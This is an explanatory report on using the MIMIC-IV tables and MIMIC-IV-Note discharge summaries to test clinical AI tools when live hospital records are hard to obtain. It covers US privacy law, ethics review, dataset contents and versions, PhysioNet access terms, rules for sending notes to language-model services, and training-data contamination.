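# Using MIMIC-IV discharge summaries in place of live patient records to evaluate clinical AI

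## Why live patient records are hard to obtain for testing AI tools

A clinical AI tool is software that uses an AI model to read patient records and then summarise, code, predict, advise or act. Its developers need to know how often it errs, and the simplest way to find out is to run it on the records of real patients in a working hospital. Few developers can get those records. Many instead test on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records (stripped of details that would identify a patient) from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and on the 331,794 discharge summaries that accompany it. The question of whether scores on those summaries are a fair guide to a tool's performance in a hospital arises mostly because the hospital's own records are so hard to get.

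A team of five might build a tool that reads hospital notes and lists each patient's diagnoses and current medicines for the family doctor. The tool does well on a few dozen notes that the team made up. To measure its error rate on, say, a thousand real cases, the team asks a nearby hospital for patient notes.

The patient cases a team would use to test an AI tool are stored in the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital stores and updates everything documented about a patient. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and therapists all write in it, and laboratory and imaging systems send it their results. Nearly 96% of US hospitals had an EHR in 2015 (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Some of the record is structured data, such as a potassium level, a dose or a date of birth. Much of it is free text, because clinicians still rely on prose to tell one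 another what they think and plan (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2023, *MIMIC-IV-Note*). The most convenient text for the team is the discharge summary, which a clinician writes at the end of a hospital stay to describe the reason for the stay, its course and the follow-up.

A live record is an identifiable patient's electronic health record in the hospital's system during care. It is still changing, so a diagnosis that a doctor enters on Monday may be gone by Wednesday. Doctors also use the record to order drugs and tests and to answer patients' messages, and software with the right permissions could do the same. These features make live records the most realistic test of a tool, but they are also why hospitals restrict access to them.

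### What US privacy law asks

The team's first obstacle is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule governs what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with protected health information (PHI), which is health information that US law treats as traceable to a person. All of the thousand notes the team wants are PHI. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, gives a laboratory report with a patient's name on it as an example of PHI. A name in a phone book becomes PHI only when someone links it to the fact that the person attended a certain clinic. An insurer's report that its members are 45 years old on average is not PHI because it doesn't identify anyone.

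The terms on which a hospital can share patient records with a team testing an AI tool depend on the purpose. If the hospital engages the team to work on its behalf, such as by checking the tool before a purchase, the team becomes a "business associate" and must sign a contract. According to HHS, the contract must set out the permitted uses of the protected health information, require security safeguards and the reporting of breaches, make the team's books available to government inspectors, and require the team to return or destroy the data at the end where feasible. A business associate is also directly liable for unauthorised use, with civil and in some cases criminal penalties. If the tool sends each note to another company's AI model over the internet, that company becomes a subcontractor, and the team must bind it to the same terms.

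The Privacy Rule also has a "minimum necessary" standard, under which a hospital should release no more PHI than the purpose requires. A doctor treating the patient is exempt and may see the whole record, but a software test is exempt only if the patients authorise it. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital that considers the entire record necessary must say so in its policies and justify it. That guidance dates from 2002 and was revised in 2003, but *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) describes the same standard and exceptions. The standard is a serious obstacle to testing AI tools because they are often designed to read the whole record. The team could request only discharge summaries, which is easier to justify, but the test would then cover less than the tool will read in use.

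### Ethics boards, security offices and lawyers

If the team wants to publish its error rate as a general finding, the work probably counts as research, and other conditions apply to using the records. HHS's *Research* sets these out. Patients can authorise the use of their records, but tracking down a thousand discharged people is slow, and those who reply may not resemble those who don't. For a study of existing records, it is more practical to get a waiver of authorisation from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews the ethics of research on people.

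The board may waive authorisation only if the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and could not practicably go ahead without PHI. To meet the privacy condition, the team needs plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them early, and a written promise not to pass the data on. The PHI condition is hard for a tool test to meet, because a board may fairly ask why a public dataset would not do. HHS's example of a suitable study is one whose researchers cannot use de-identified information. While planning, the team may inspect records without a waiver, provided that no PHI leaves the hospital.

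Ethics review takes weeks or months. *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*, from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, gives a median of 45 days from submission to decision for expedited review, the lighter procedure for low-risk studies, and 73 days for review by the full board. Expedited review took 64 days on average, 38 of which were spent waiting for the study team, sponsors and other reviewers rather than the ethics office. The body that accredits US research-protection programmes reported shorter medians for 2022, which Indiana University publishes beside its own figures: 18 days for expedited approval and 42 for full-board approval. At UT Southwestern in Dallas, the monthly median for expedited review ranged from 24 to 51 days between December 2023 and December 2024, so even an institution's own past review times are only a rough guide to how long a new review will take.

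A hospital's security office may delay a project before it reaches the ethics board. *Implementing a Patient Portal for the Remote Follow-Up of Self-Isolating Patients* describes an app that a Montreal hospital used to follow COVID-19 patients at home. The project's principal investigator thought the security department had blocked it for about four months, during which the team could not submit it for ethics review. This is one person's recollection of one project, but it matters for scheduling because the delays can run one after another.

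Lawyers must then agree on a contract for transferring, storing and using the data. *Waiting for data* (Mello, Triantis and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with the university officials who negotiate these contracts, concluded that legal deadlock, which researchers tend to blame for the wait, may matter less than clumsy procedure, incomplete information, unresponsive faculty and data suppliers with little incentive to hurry. Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than ‘overlawyering’* reports that 59 officials were interviewed and that the two biggest barriers were the administrators' workload and slow replies from the investigators themselves. A small team can reply faster, but it can do little about the hospital's lack of incentive, which is probably the deeper problem, since the hospital carries the risk of a leak while the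 team gets the results.

*Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications*, a study of US nursing homes, shows how long it can take to get access to patient data, even when the data are already de-identified. The researchers had funding in September 2022 and ethics approval in January 2023. In May 2023 they sent a contract proposal to the federal agency that runs Medicare. After two rounds of comments and an internal review, the contract was signed in March 2024, ten months after submission and eighteen months after funding.

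Companies seem to find the process slower than universities do. In *Time to Agreement for U-I Sponsored Research*, a survey by UIDP, a US network of universities and companies, 71% of university respondents estimated that a research agreement between a university and a company takes six months or less, while 54% of industry respondents estimated seven months or more. These estimates were made from memory and covered research contracts in general. Some of the steps overlap, so adding up all these figures would overstate the total, but a five-person company with no contacts at the hospital would be sensible to allow most of a year.

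### From permission to a usable test

After the agreements are signed, the team still has no data. Hospitals generally buy their EHR from a vendor (Epic and Oracle Health are the largest in the United States), and outside software accesses records through the vendor's interfaces. Hospital staff have to register the tool, decide which kinds of data it may read, and find where their hospital stores them. Vendors supply practice systems for this stage, but the patients in them are invented, so the team cannot use them to measure errors on real patients. It is often simpler for a hospital analyst to extract a batch of old notes, which gives the team real records but not live ones.

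Testing on the live system can also disrupt care. Heavy queries can slow the system for nurses. A clinician who sees the tool's output may act on it before anyone knows how reliable it is, and if the tool can write in the record, a wrong diagnosis may be copied from note to note after the test ends. Hospitals can reduce these risks with a silent evaluation, in which the tool runs on live records but treating clinicians do not see its output. This still requires every permission described so far.

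To measure a tool's error rate, the team also needs a reference answer for each case, meaning a label or text to score the tool against. For a list of diagnoses, a clinician has to read the notes to produce one. If a case takes ten minutes to read and two clinicians read each one to measure how often they disagree, a thousand cases take about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time clinical work, before anyone settles the disagreements. The readers also need permission to see the records, which rules out cheap online labour. De-identified data only partly remove this restriction and take just as long to read.

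Difficult access helps explain why most published tests don't use real patient data, though exam questions are also convenient because they come with answers. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies of language models on health-care tasks and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. The share is higher in ophthalmology, where *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* counts 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) with real patient data and another 48 that gave too little detail to tell. These counts can include studies that used de-identified copies of records, so the share using live records can only be smaller.

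### Europe

European teams face a different law but similar waits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under legal safeguards, and member states have implemented the research exception differently. In *Toward the Use of Real‐World Data for Regulatory and HTA Decision‐Making*, partners in six EU-funded projects complain of differing interpretations of the law, approvals from several bodies and high fees. *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland’s Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System* estimates that researchers in Ireland typically wait 6 to 12 months even for anonymised maternity records. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, should replace much of this with an application to a national access body. Approved users will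 work on the data inside a secure computing environment, and testing AI systems is a permitted purpose. The rules on secondary use (use for something other than the patient's own care) apply from March 2029 for most kinds of data, including EHRs, and from March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data.

### De-identification as the way round

In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer restricts patient records once a hospital has properly de-identified them, which means removing or altering identifying details so that the records may be shared for research. HIPAA then requires neither patient authorisation nor a waiver. HHS accepts two methods of de-identification.

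Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include names, places smaller than a state (except the first three digits of most ZIP codes), every part of a date except the year, ages over 89, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. For example, a record that describes the patient as a former president of the state university does not meet this requirement, even if the name has been removed.

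The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training judges that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other available information, is "very small", and documents the analysis. This can preserve details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates, but it requires hiring the expert and defending the judgement. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains under either method.

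Both de-identification methods are fairly easy to apply to a table, where surnames sit in a labelled column. The law also requires names to be removed from free text such as discharge summaries, but a person or a program has to find them first. Some text is ambiguous. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio. Checking several hundred thousand narratives for such ambiguities, and for mentions of daughters, employers and home towns, is expensive. Johnson, Pollard and their colleagues say that cost and complexity are often the major barrier to creating collections of clinical text, and that the lack of shared notes has slowed research on them. A hospital that pays for de-identification gets little in return from the outsiders who benefit.

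Beth Israel Deaconess released patient records anyway, partly because of an older habit of sharing. In the 1980s, researchers normally kept their clinical databases to themselves, according to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*. Roger Mark of MIT needed heart recordings to test software that detects irregular heartbeats. He and his team collected them from patients at the Boston hospital and added more than 100,000 annotations by hand, but then gave the database away. Competing groups tested their algorithms on the same heartbeats, and the database eventually became part of a federal requirement for evaluating commercial algorithms.

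*From PhysioNet to foundation models* describes how Mark and colleagues at MIT, the hospital and Boston University founded PhysioNet in 1999, with money from the US National Institutes of Health, to share data of this kind online. The site now holds more than 400 datasets, most of them added after 2020, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. PhysioNet reports over 250,000 registered users in more than 180 countries and 49,000 articles since 2001 that refer to its resources. MIT IMES's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* reports more than 15,000 publications citing PhysioNet in a single recent year, which is close to a third of the total if the two counts are comparable. Both counts cover everything on the site, including heart recordings as well as MIMIC.

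MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, was unusual in letting researchers anywhere reuse hospital records under fairly permissive terms, and it was widely used. MIMIC-IV continues this scheme. To get access, a researcher completes some training, passes a credentials check and signs a data use agreement with PhysioNet. A small team testing an AI tool therefore doesn't have to deal with a hospital's lawyers, security office and EHR vendor. The team can also compare its tool's error rate with those of other tools on the same notes, which a private extract from a local hospital would not allow.

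## What MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-IV-Note contain

Researchers who get access can download two datasets. MIMIC-IV consists of tables, with a row for each admission, laboratory result, drug order or billing code. MIMIC-IV-Note contains the text of the discharge summaries and more than two million radiology reports. Both identify patients by the same random numbers, so a researcher can match a summary to the test results from the same stay. But the tables are newer than the text, and about two in five of the admissions they list have no summary.

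### From the hospital's systems to the tables

The data come from Beth Israel Deaconess's hospital-wide EHR and from MetaVision, a program its intensive-care staff use to chart measurements and treatments at the bedside. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the hospital gathers most of the data in a secure warehouse, and that the researchers copy what they need to servers at MIT.

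MIMIC-IV includes patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit during the collection period, except those who were under 18 at their first visit or who need extra protection. It contains every row that belongs to the included patients, so a planned hip replacement is in the data only if the same patient also visited the emergency department or needed intensive care at some point in those years.

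The researchers then merge many small tables into fewer large ones and drop the audit trails, which log who changed an entry and when. Other parts of a record's history are missing too. For example, a laboratory that grows bacteria from a blood sample usually sends doctors interim findings, but the MIMIC-IV table of cultures has only the final one. In the last step, the researchers de-identify the data by replacing patient identifiers with random numbers, shifting the dates and blanking out identifying words in free text.

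Johnson and colleagues did not clean the recorded values, so that the data would resemble real clinical data, and they warn users to expect implausible ones. If a nurse typed 700 kg for a patient who weighed 70 kg, the table has 700. This is mostly an advantage for testing a tool, because the tool will meet the same errors in a hospital, but it is a problem when the wrong value serves as the reference answer. The researchers did run automatic checks on the data's structure, requiring, for instance, that every diagnosis code appear in the code dictionary and that at least 99% of intensive-care stays have a billed diagnosis. Such checks can catch rows lost in the transfer from the hospital, but not a mistyped weight.

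### The modules

The tables are grouped into modules by where the data came from. MIMIC's online documentation lists five: hospital, intensive care, emergency department, chest X-rays and notes. The MIMIC-IV download includes only the first two, and the others are separate datasets on PhysioNet. Every patient appears in the hospital module, but many are missing from one or more of the rest.

In the hospital module, the *patients* table has one row per person, identified by a random number, the subject_id. The *admissions* table has one row per hospital stay, identified by a second random number, the hadm_id. Most other tables refer to these two numbers. In *labevents*, the table of laboratory results, a potassium reading is a row with both numbers, a code for the test, the time, the value and the normal range. A small dictionary table lists the name of the test for each code.

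MIMIC-IV records medicines in several tables because ordering a drug and giving it are separate events. The *prescriptions* table contains the orders. The *emar* table contains what nurses gave, which they record by scanning the patient's wristband and the medicine's barcode. A nurse who gives 200 mg as two 100 mg tablets creates one row in *emar* and three in its detail table, one for the whole dose and one for each tablet, so a poorly written script could count the dose three times. The hospital introduced the scanning system between 2014 and 2016, so for earlier stays researchers can see what doctors ordered but often not what the patient received.

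The hospital module also has the billing codes, the diagnosis and procedure codes that hospital coders assign after reading the signed notes.

The largest table in the intensive care module is *chartevents*, which holds heart rates, ventilator settings and other bedside observations. Each row records when the measurement applies and when staff validated it. Frequent vital signs exist only for intensive care. There are 94,458 intensive care stays and 546,028 admissions, so at most about 17% of admissions include these observations, and there is little data for evaluating tools that detect deterioration on ordinary wards. A patient who leaves intensive care for an operation and then returns is counted as having two stays, because the researchers found no reliable way to tell planned returns from unplanned ones.

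*MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers about 425,000 emergency department visits between 2011 and 2019. Its *triage* table gives the patient's complaint in a few words, as staff noted it on arrival. Another table lists the medicines the patient was taking at home. The chest X-ray data cover a shorter period, 2011 to 2016.

The notes module has two main tables, *discharge* and *radiology*, one for each kind of note it contains. According to MIMIC's documentation, each row of the *discharge* table has random numbers identifying the patient and the stay, an identifier for the note, two times and a single text field containing the whole summary. The *radiology* table has 2,321,355 reports on 237,427 patients. Only 145,915 patients have discharge summaries, presumably because many people have imaging in the emergency department but are not admitted.

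### Versions, and the stays without a summary

MIMIC-IV has grown and shrunk between releases, as the counts that Johnson and colleagues publish with it show.

| Version | Released | Patients | Admissions | Intensive-care stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | June 2022 | 315,460 | 454,324 | 76,943 |
| 2.2 | January 2023 | 299,712 | 431,231 | 73,181 |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | July and October 2024 | 364,627 | 546,028 | 94,458 |

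The numbers fell after version 2.0 because the researchers withheld 15,748 patients as a test set, and rose in version 3.0 because they added stays from 2020 to 2022. Of the 364,627 patients, 141,175 visited the emergency department but never had a hospital stay. Version 3.1 mainly fixed mistakes in 3.0. One was an accidental change to the codes for some laboratory tests, which meant that a script written for version 2.2 might fetch the wrong result or none. Scores that depend on laboratory values from version 3.0 are worth recomputing.

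The current version of MIMIC-IV is 3.1, dated 11 October 2024, which PhysioNet (2026) listed on its front page in November 2026. The change log on MIMIC's own website is out of date and still gives 2.2 as the latest version. The latest version of MIMIC-IV-Note is 2.2.

Johnson and colleagues published that version of the notes on 6 January 2023, a year and a half before version 3.0 added the 2020–2022 stays to the tables. The notes follow the same inclusion rules as MIMIC-IV, which at that time ended in 2019, and *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, a dataset extracted from the summaries, gives their span as 2008 to 2019. The stays added in version 3.0 should therefore have no summaries. Anyone with access can check this in a few minutes by searching the *discharge* table for the new stays' hadm_ids.

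If each summary belongs to a different stay, the 331,794 summaries cover about 77% of the admissions in version 2.2 and about 61% of those in version 3.1. Of the 214,234 admissions in version 3.1 without a summary, 114,797 lack one because they were added after version 2.2. The other 99,437 are older stays and are unlikely to be a random sample of all older stays, so a test on the summaries may not represent all of the hospital's admissions even within the years that the notes cover. Researchers who pair the notes with version 3.1 should match them by stay, because matching by patient could attach a summary from 2015 to an admission in 2021.

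### What is in a discharge summary

Discharge summaries at Beth Israel Deaconess follow a fairly consistent layout. The example below is invented and much shorter than most real ones. Three underscores mark where de-identification removed text.

```
Name: ___                      Unit No: ___
Admission Date: ___            Discharge Date: ___
Date of Birth: ___             Sex: F
Service: MEDICINE

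Allergies: Penicillins
Chief Complaint: Fever and cough
Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure: None

History of Present Illness:
Three days of fever and cough with green sputum. Her daughter
brought her in after she became confused.

Past Medical History: Emphysema, hypertension, left hip replacement
Social History: ___

Physical Exam:
On admission: temperature 101.2, blood pressure 98/60, oxygen 89%
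on room air. Crackles at the right lung base.
At discharge: temperature 98.4, oxygen 94% on room air. Lungs clear.

Pertinent Results:
Creatinine 1.9 on admission, 1.0 at discharge.
Chest X-ray: right lower lobe pneumonia.

In the Brief Hospital Course section of a discharge summary, a clinician might write that a patient's pneumonia was treated with levofloxacin because she is allergic to penicillin. The clinician might add that her acute kidney injury was likely due to dehydration while taking lisinopril, that it resolved with fluids, and that lisinopril was stopped, for her doctor to review.

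Medications on Admission: lisinopril 20 mg daily, tiotropium inhaler
Discharge Medications: levofloxacin 750 mg daily for 2 more days,
tiotropium inhaler

Discharge Disposition: Home with service
Discharge Diagnosis: Pneumonia. Secondary: acute kidney injury
Discharge Condition: Alert and clear. Walks with a cane.

Discharge Instructions:
You had a lung infection. Please do not take lisinopril until your
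doctor has repeated your kidney blood test.
```

Real summaries do not always have every section. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each section contains text. The team mainly wanted to turn the summaries into tables that other researchers could query, and published the tables on PhysioNet in October 2026 under the same access controls as the notes.

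The researchers began with 331,793 summaries, one fewer than the published count. They discarded notes of other types, notes in unusual formats, and notes whose sections were out of order or severely incomplete, which left 300,720. A program then split each summary at its headings and found 24 kinds of section, eight of which (such as the name and the date of birth) are always blank. De-identification had also damaged some headings, so "Discharge ___" could introduce either the patient's condition or the place the patient went to. The program resolved most of these cases using the usual order of the sections, and the researchers resolved the remaining 5,461 by hand.

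The 16 sections with content appear below, each with its nearest equivalent in the MIMIC tables and the share of the 300,720 admissions in which it has text.

| Section | Admissions with text | Nearest structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100.0% | *patients* table |
| Service | 100.0% | *services* table |
| Allergies | 98.6% | A few billing codes |
| Chief complaint | 98.5% | Triage complaint, emergency arrivals only |
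| Major procedures | 53.1% | Procedure billing codes |
| History of present illness | 98.6% | None |
| Past medical history | 96.5% | Billing codes for some past conditions |
| Physical examination | 98.0% | None |
| Pertinent results | 80.3% | None for the clinician's selection and interpretation |
| Brief hospital course | 88.8% | None |
| Medications on admission | 91.5% | Home medicines list, emergency arrivals only |
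| Discharge medications | 95.1% | None |
| Discharge disposition | 100.0% | *admissions* table, with gaps |
| Discharge diagnosis | 98.9% | Diagnosis billing codes |
| Discharge condition | 99.8% | None |
| Discharge instructions | 97.0% | None |

The low figure for major procedures is mostly harmless, because many patients have no procedure. Billing codes record one for 175,599 of these admissions, or 58%, which is not far from the section's 53.1%. Missing brief hospital courses matter more, because this section describes what happened during the stay and many tests ask a model to write it. About one summary in nine lacks it, and the true share is probably higher because the researchers had already removed the least complete notes. *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC* contains 270,033 hospital courses, about 81% of all the summaries, though its own filters may account for some of the difference. That is slightly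 under half of the 546,028 admissions in version 3.1.

Tests often need several sections at once. The two percentages imply that between 83.9% and 88.8% of the filtered admissions have both a hospital course and a list of discharge medications. That is at least 252,370 cases, far more than a small team could check by hand.

The 97.0% for discharge instructions conflicts with the 2023 paper, in which Johnson and colleagues wrote that de-identification had removed the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections because they held mostly social and logistical details that made patients easier to identify. The published notes do contain discharge instructions. Schwethelm and colleagues found text in that section for 291,647 admissions, and *Discharge Me!*, a 2024 research competition, had entrants generate that section using data from 109,168 emergency admissions. Johnson and colleagues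 also mention discharge instructions in their description of the notes dataset. The 2023 paper does seem to be right about Social History, which is not among the 16 sections with text. Some of the same facts appear under past medical history, where doctors also note smoking, drinking and how well a patient copes at home.

### How accurate the extracted tables are

Schwethelm and colleagues used simple rules to extract the easiest fields and Google's Gemini models for complicated ones such as medicine lists. They used a setting that prevents the Gemini service from storing the data it receives. They kept three narrative sections word for word: the history of present illness, the hospital course and the discharge instructions. The extraction cost €1,895 in model fees.

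Three doctors then checked the extracted items against the original text in 171 cases for each section that a model had helped to process. Accuracy was the number of correct items divided by the total of correct, wrong and missed items. It ranged from 92.2% for pertinent results to 99.8% for allergies, with discharge medications at 97.2%. Omissions were the most common error (231 among 13,744 judgements), and the doctors found only 14 invented items.

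The score is lower when every item in a list has to be correct. All discharge medicines were correct in 84.8% of cases, and all items of past medical history in 72.8%. The score excludes the 24.2% of judgements on discharge medicines that the doctors marked as ambiguous. Many of these came from one doctor who used the label whenever a note omitted a medicine's strength, so the figure reflects the notes more than the extraction.

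These errors limit what the small team can detect when it tests a tool that lists diagnoses and current medicines. A tool that disagrees with the extracted medicine lists on three items in a hundred may have made no mistakes. The team could use the tables to pick cases and do most of the scoring, then have a clinician check the disagreements against the original summaries. Even a perfect extraction would only match what the doctor wrote, which may be wrong.

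### Facts that exist only in the text

A researcher with only the MIMIC-IV tables could reconstruct much of the invented patient's stay. The creatinine results would be in *labevents*, the levofloxacin in *prescriptions*, and pneumonia and kidney injury among the billing codes. The X-ray finding would be in a radiology report, which MIMIC-IV-Note contains alongside the discharge summaries.

A patient's penicillin allergy would probably be missing from MIMIC-IV's tables. There is no allergy table, and Schwethelm and colleagues found allergy billing codes for only 2,211 of their admissions, while the discharge summaries name at least one allergen for 169,595. The tables also omit doctors' examination findings, such as crackles in the lungs, and would not show that a patient walks with a cane.

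Lists of home medicines are available for only some admissions. The discharge summary includes one for 275,035 admissions, and the emergency department recorded one for 116,387. When a patient has both lists, they often differ. Only about 45% of the medicine names in the summaries match the emergency list exactly, and about 74% match after a program converts the names to active ingredients. The remaining quarter are not necessarily errors, because the lists differ in timing, completeness and how specifically they name each drug, but neither list is safe to use alone as a reference answer.

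No table lists the medicines a patient should take after leaving the hospital. The prescriptions and administration records cover drugs ordered or given during the stay, many of which are stopped at discharge. The team's tool is meant to tell a family doctor what the patient takes now, so its reference answers have to come from the summary. The reason for a change is harder still to recover. Even the extracted tables would show only that lisinopril was on this patient's first list and not on her second. The explanation, that the drug may have contributed to her kidney injury, is in two lines of the hospital course.

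## Who may use the data, and whether AI models have already seen it

The small team needs both datasets, which PhysioNet releases only to approved users. Each user signs a contract that limits what they may do with the text, including which AI models they may use to process it. The contract also helps keep the summaries out of AI training data, though nobody can be sure it has succeeded.

### Getting access

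Each team member applies separately to become a credentialed user and names a reference in the application. According to MIMIC's documentation, students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor, and people who are not listed in an easily found directory of their organisation must name a supervisor or colleague. Applicants may not name themselves.

Applicants also take an online course, Data or Specimens Only Research, from the CITI Program, a US provider of research-ethics training. MIT (2025) tells students that the course may take several hours and that they should register through the university, not as independent learners. PhysioNet asks for the training report, and sending only the certificate may delay the application.

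After approval, the user signs the data use agreement on each dataset's page, once for MIMIC-IV and again for MIMIC-IV-Note. Cloud access then opens immediately.

MIMIC's documentation says approval may take several business days, but it will probably take longer now. On 18 June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays after staffing changes in its research group, which handles applications in order of arrival. It did not estimate the wait and had posted no update by 21 November. It advised applicants to use an institutional email address and to remind their reference to reply promptly. PhysioNet may discard a clearly incomplete form without telling the applicant. A command-line program it released in November lists the steps a user still has to complete.

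### What users promise

PhysioNet's agreement, now at version 1.5.0, has ten short clauses. Users promise to keep the data secure, not to try to identify any person or institution, and to avoid revealing anyone's identity in what they publish. If they find a passage that might identify someone, they must report where it is. They may use the data only for lawful scientific research, and they may not share access with anyone. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue.

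The ban on sharing also applies within the team. A clinician who checks the tool's mistakes against the summaries needs her own approved account, and the team can't keep the files in a folder open to the whole company.

Companies can use the data for research. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-III notes at a company, Lightning Rod Labs. Testing a product only to get a score for a sales brochure would be harder to justify as scientific research. Users who openly publish results must put the code that produced them in a repository open to other researchers. The agreement does not define how much of a commercial product counts as that code, so a vendor should settle this before publishing a score.

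### Users in six countries

PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) bars users from certain datasets if they connect from, or have affiliations in, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It also bars "covered persons", a legal category that includes foreign companies based in one of those countries or at least half owned by one. PhysioNet did this to comply with a US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025, with full enforcement from July. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) similarly barred institutions in those countries from NIH's own controlled-access repositories.

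PhysioNet's announcement refers only to "certain controlled-access datasets", but these probably include MIMIC-IV. According to the legal blog Healthcare Law Insights, the Justice Department's rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people in the US, and MIMIC-IV covers far more than that. The rule applies even if the data is de-identified.

In one apparent counterexample, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used MIMIC-IV 3.1 at two universities in Hong Kong for *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* But that version came out nine months before PhysioNet announced the block, so they may have downloaded it in the meantime. Anyone in an affected country can use PhysioNet's new program to check whether their account can download the files.

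### Sending the notes to an AI model

The data use agreement does not mention AI models, and researchers asked PhysioNet whether they could use services like ChatGPT. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) states that pasting the data into ChatGPT, or sending it to OpenAI through a programming interface (API), counts as sharing it with a third party. It suggested four services that researchers could use instead, from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. To use Microsoft's, researchers had to opt out of human review, because they had no right to let Microsoft process the data to detect abuse.

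The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), dates from 24 September 2025 and is stricter. PhysioNet no longer suggests any particular service and strongly recommends running models locally, on computers the researchers control. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure it has zero data retention, meaning that it stores nothing they send, and verify that the provider doesn't train models on the data and that its staff don't review it. PhysioNet warns that a service advertised as zero-retention may still log or cache text, and that providers may change their terms without notice. Researchers who can't verify how a service handles the data should not use that service.

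Taken literally, the notice is inconsistent, because PhysioNet says that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs and then sets conditions for doing so. The sensible interpretation is that a provider has not gained access to the text if it keeps none of it and lets nobody look at it. PhysioNet holds the researcher responsible for compliance, so the researcher bears the risk if this interpretation is wrong.

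Zhu and colleagues took the safest course and ran every language model on their own server, which only credentialed project members could use. Only aggregate statistics left the server. Four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each were enough to run compressed models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a small company could do the same. But the researchers could not include any proprietary models, and they caution against extending some of their findings to the most capable models.

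In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models explain discharge plans to simulated patients. They ran the open models locally and used OpenAI's models through an account with zero data retention. The best OpenAI model scored 0.72 for how much the simulated patients understood, and the best local model scored 0.55. The local models were from an older generation, so the gap may be smaller now, but a rule allowing only local models would have excluded the highest-scoring model.

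Turtel and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write and grade their questions and compared their own model with OpenAI's GPT-5. They say only that they used providers "confirmed to comply" with the data terms. Nobody else can check this without knowing the settings they used. A sentence naming the service, the retention setting and the date of the check would be enough.

### Testing a vendor's hosted tool

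These conditions are hardest to meet for a finished product that runs on its vendor's servers. If a hospital researcher compares several commercial summarising tools on MIMIC, every summary she uploads goes to a vendor and often to the company that supplies the vendor's AI model. A vendor that keeps customers' notes to fix faults or improve its product cannot meet the terms. To test such a tool on MIMIC, the researcher would have to persuade the vendor and its supplier to turn off storage, training and human review for her account, or to install the tool on a system she controls.

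The same tool may be lawful in a hospital, where a business associate contract can allow the vendor to store identifiable notes. Published MIMIC scores therefore probably over-represent open models and the large providers that offer zero retention, and a hospital may find no score for the product it is considering buying.

The five-person team has more control because it is building its own tool. If the tool relies on a hosted model that does not meet PhysioNet's conditions, the team could substitute a local model for the test, but it would then be measuring the error rate of a different product. It would be better to build the tool on a model that the team can lawfully use with both MIMIC and future customers' notes.

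### How the summaries could reach training data

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test data. A contaminated model may give a patient's diagnosis from memorized text instead of working it out, and so score higher than it would on a new patient. MIMIC is probably less exposed than medical exam questions, because developers gather much of their training text from the open web and PhysioNet keeps the MIMIC files behind a login. But the text can still get out in several ways.

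MIMIC data could leak through derived datasets, which researchers make by extracting or annotating parts of it. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat these datasets as sensitive and share them only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the source. Jang and colleagues plan to release their 320 cases this way. However, PhysioNet relies on researchers to follow the guidelines. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, aprilchia's *modeling_data* carries PhysioNet's licence for MIMIC-IV 3.1. This doesn't prove a leak, because owners can restrict downloads on Hugging Face, and the files appear to describe patients' states and may not include any notes. But PhysioNet has less control over copies hosted elsewhere.

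Text can also leak when a researcher quotes part of a note in a paper or pastes one into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. Turtel and colleagues avoided the first problem by using an invented patient as their example. Excerpts in papers would expose only a tiny share of the summaries, but that share might include the cases that other researchers discuss and reuse.

Text from MIMIC could also reach a new model through an older one trained on it. PhysioNet's guidelines treat models trained on MIMIC as sensitive too, presumably because a model can reproduce passages from its training data. If people publish text that such a model wrote, developers may collect it to train another model.

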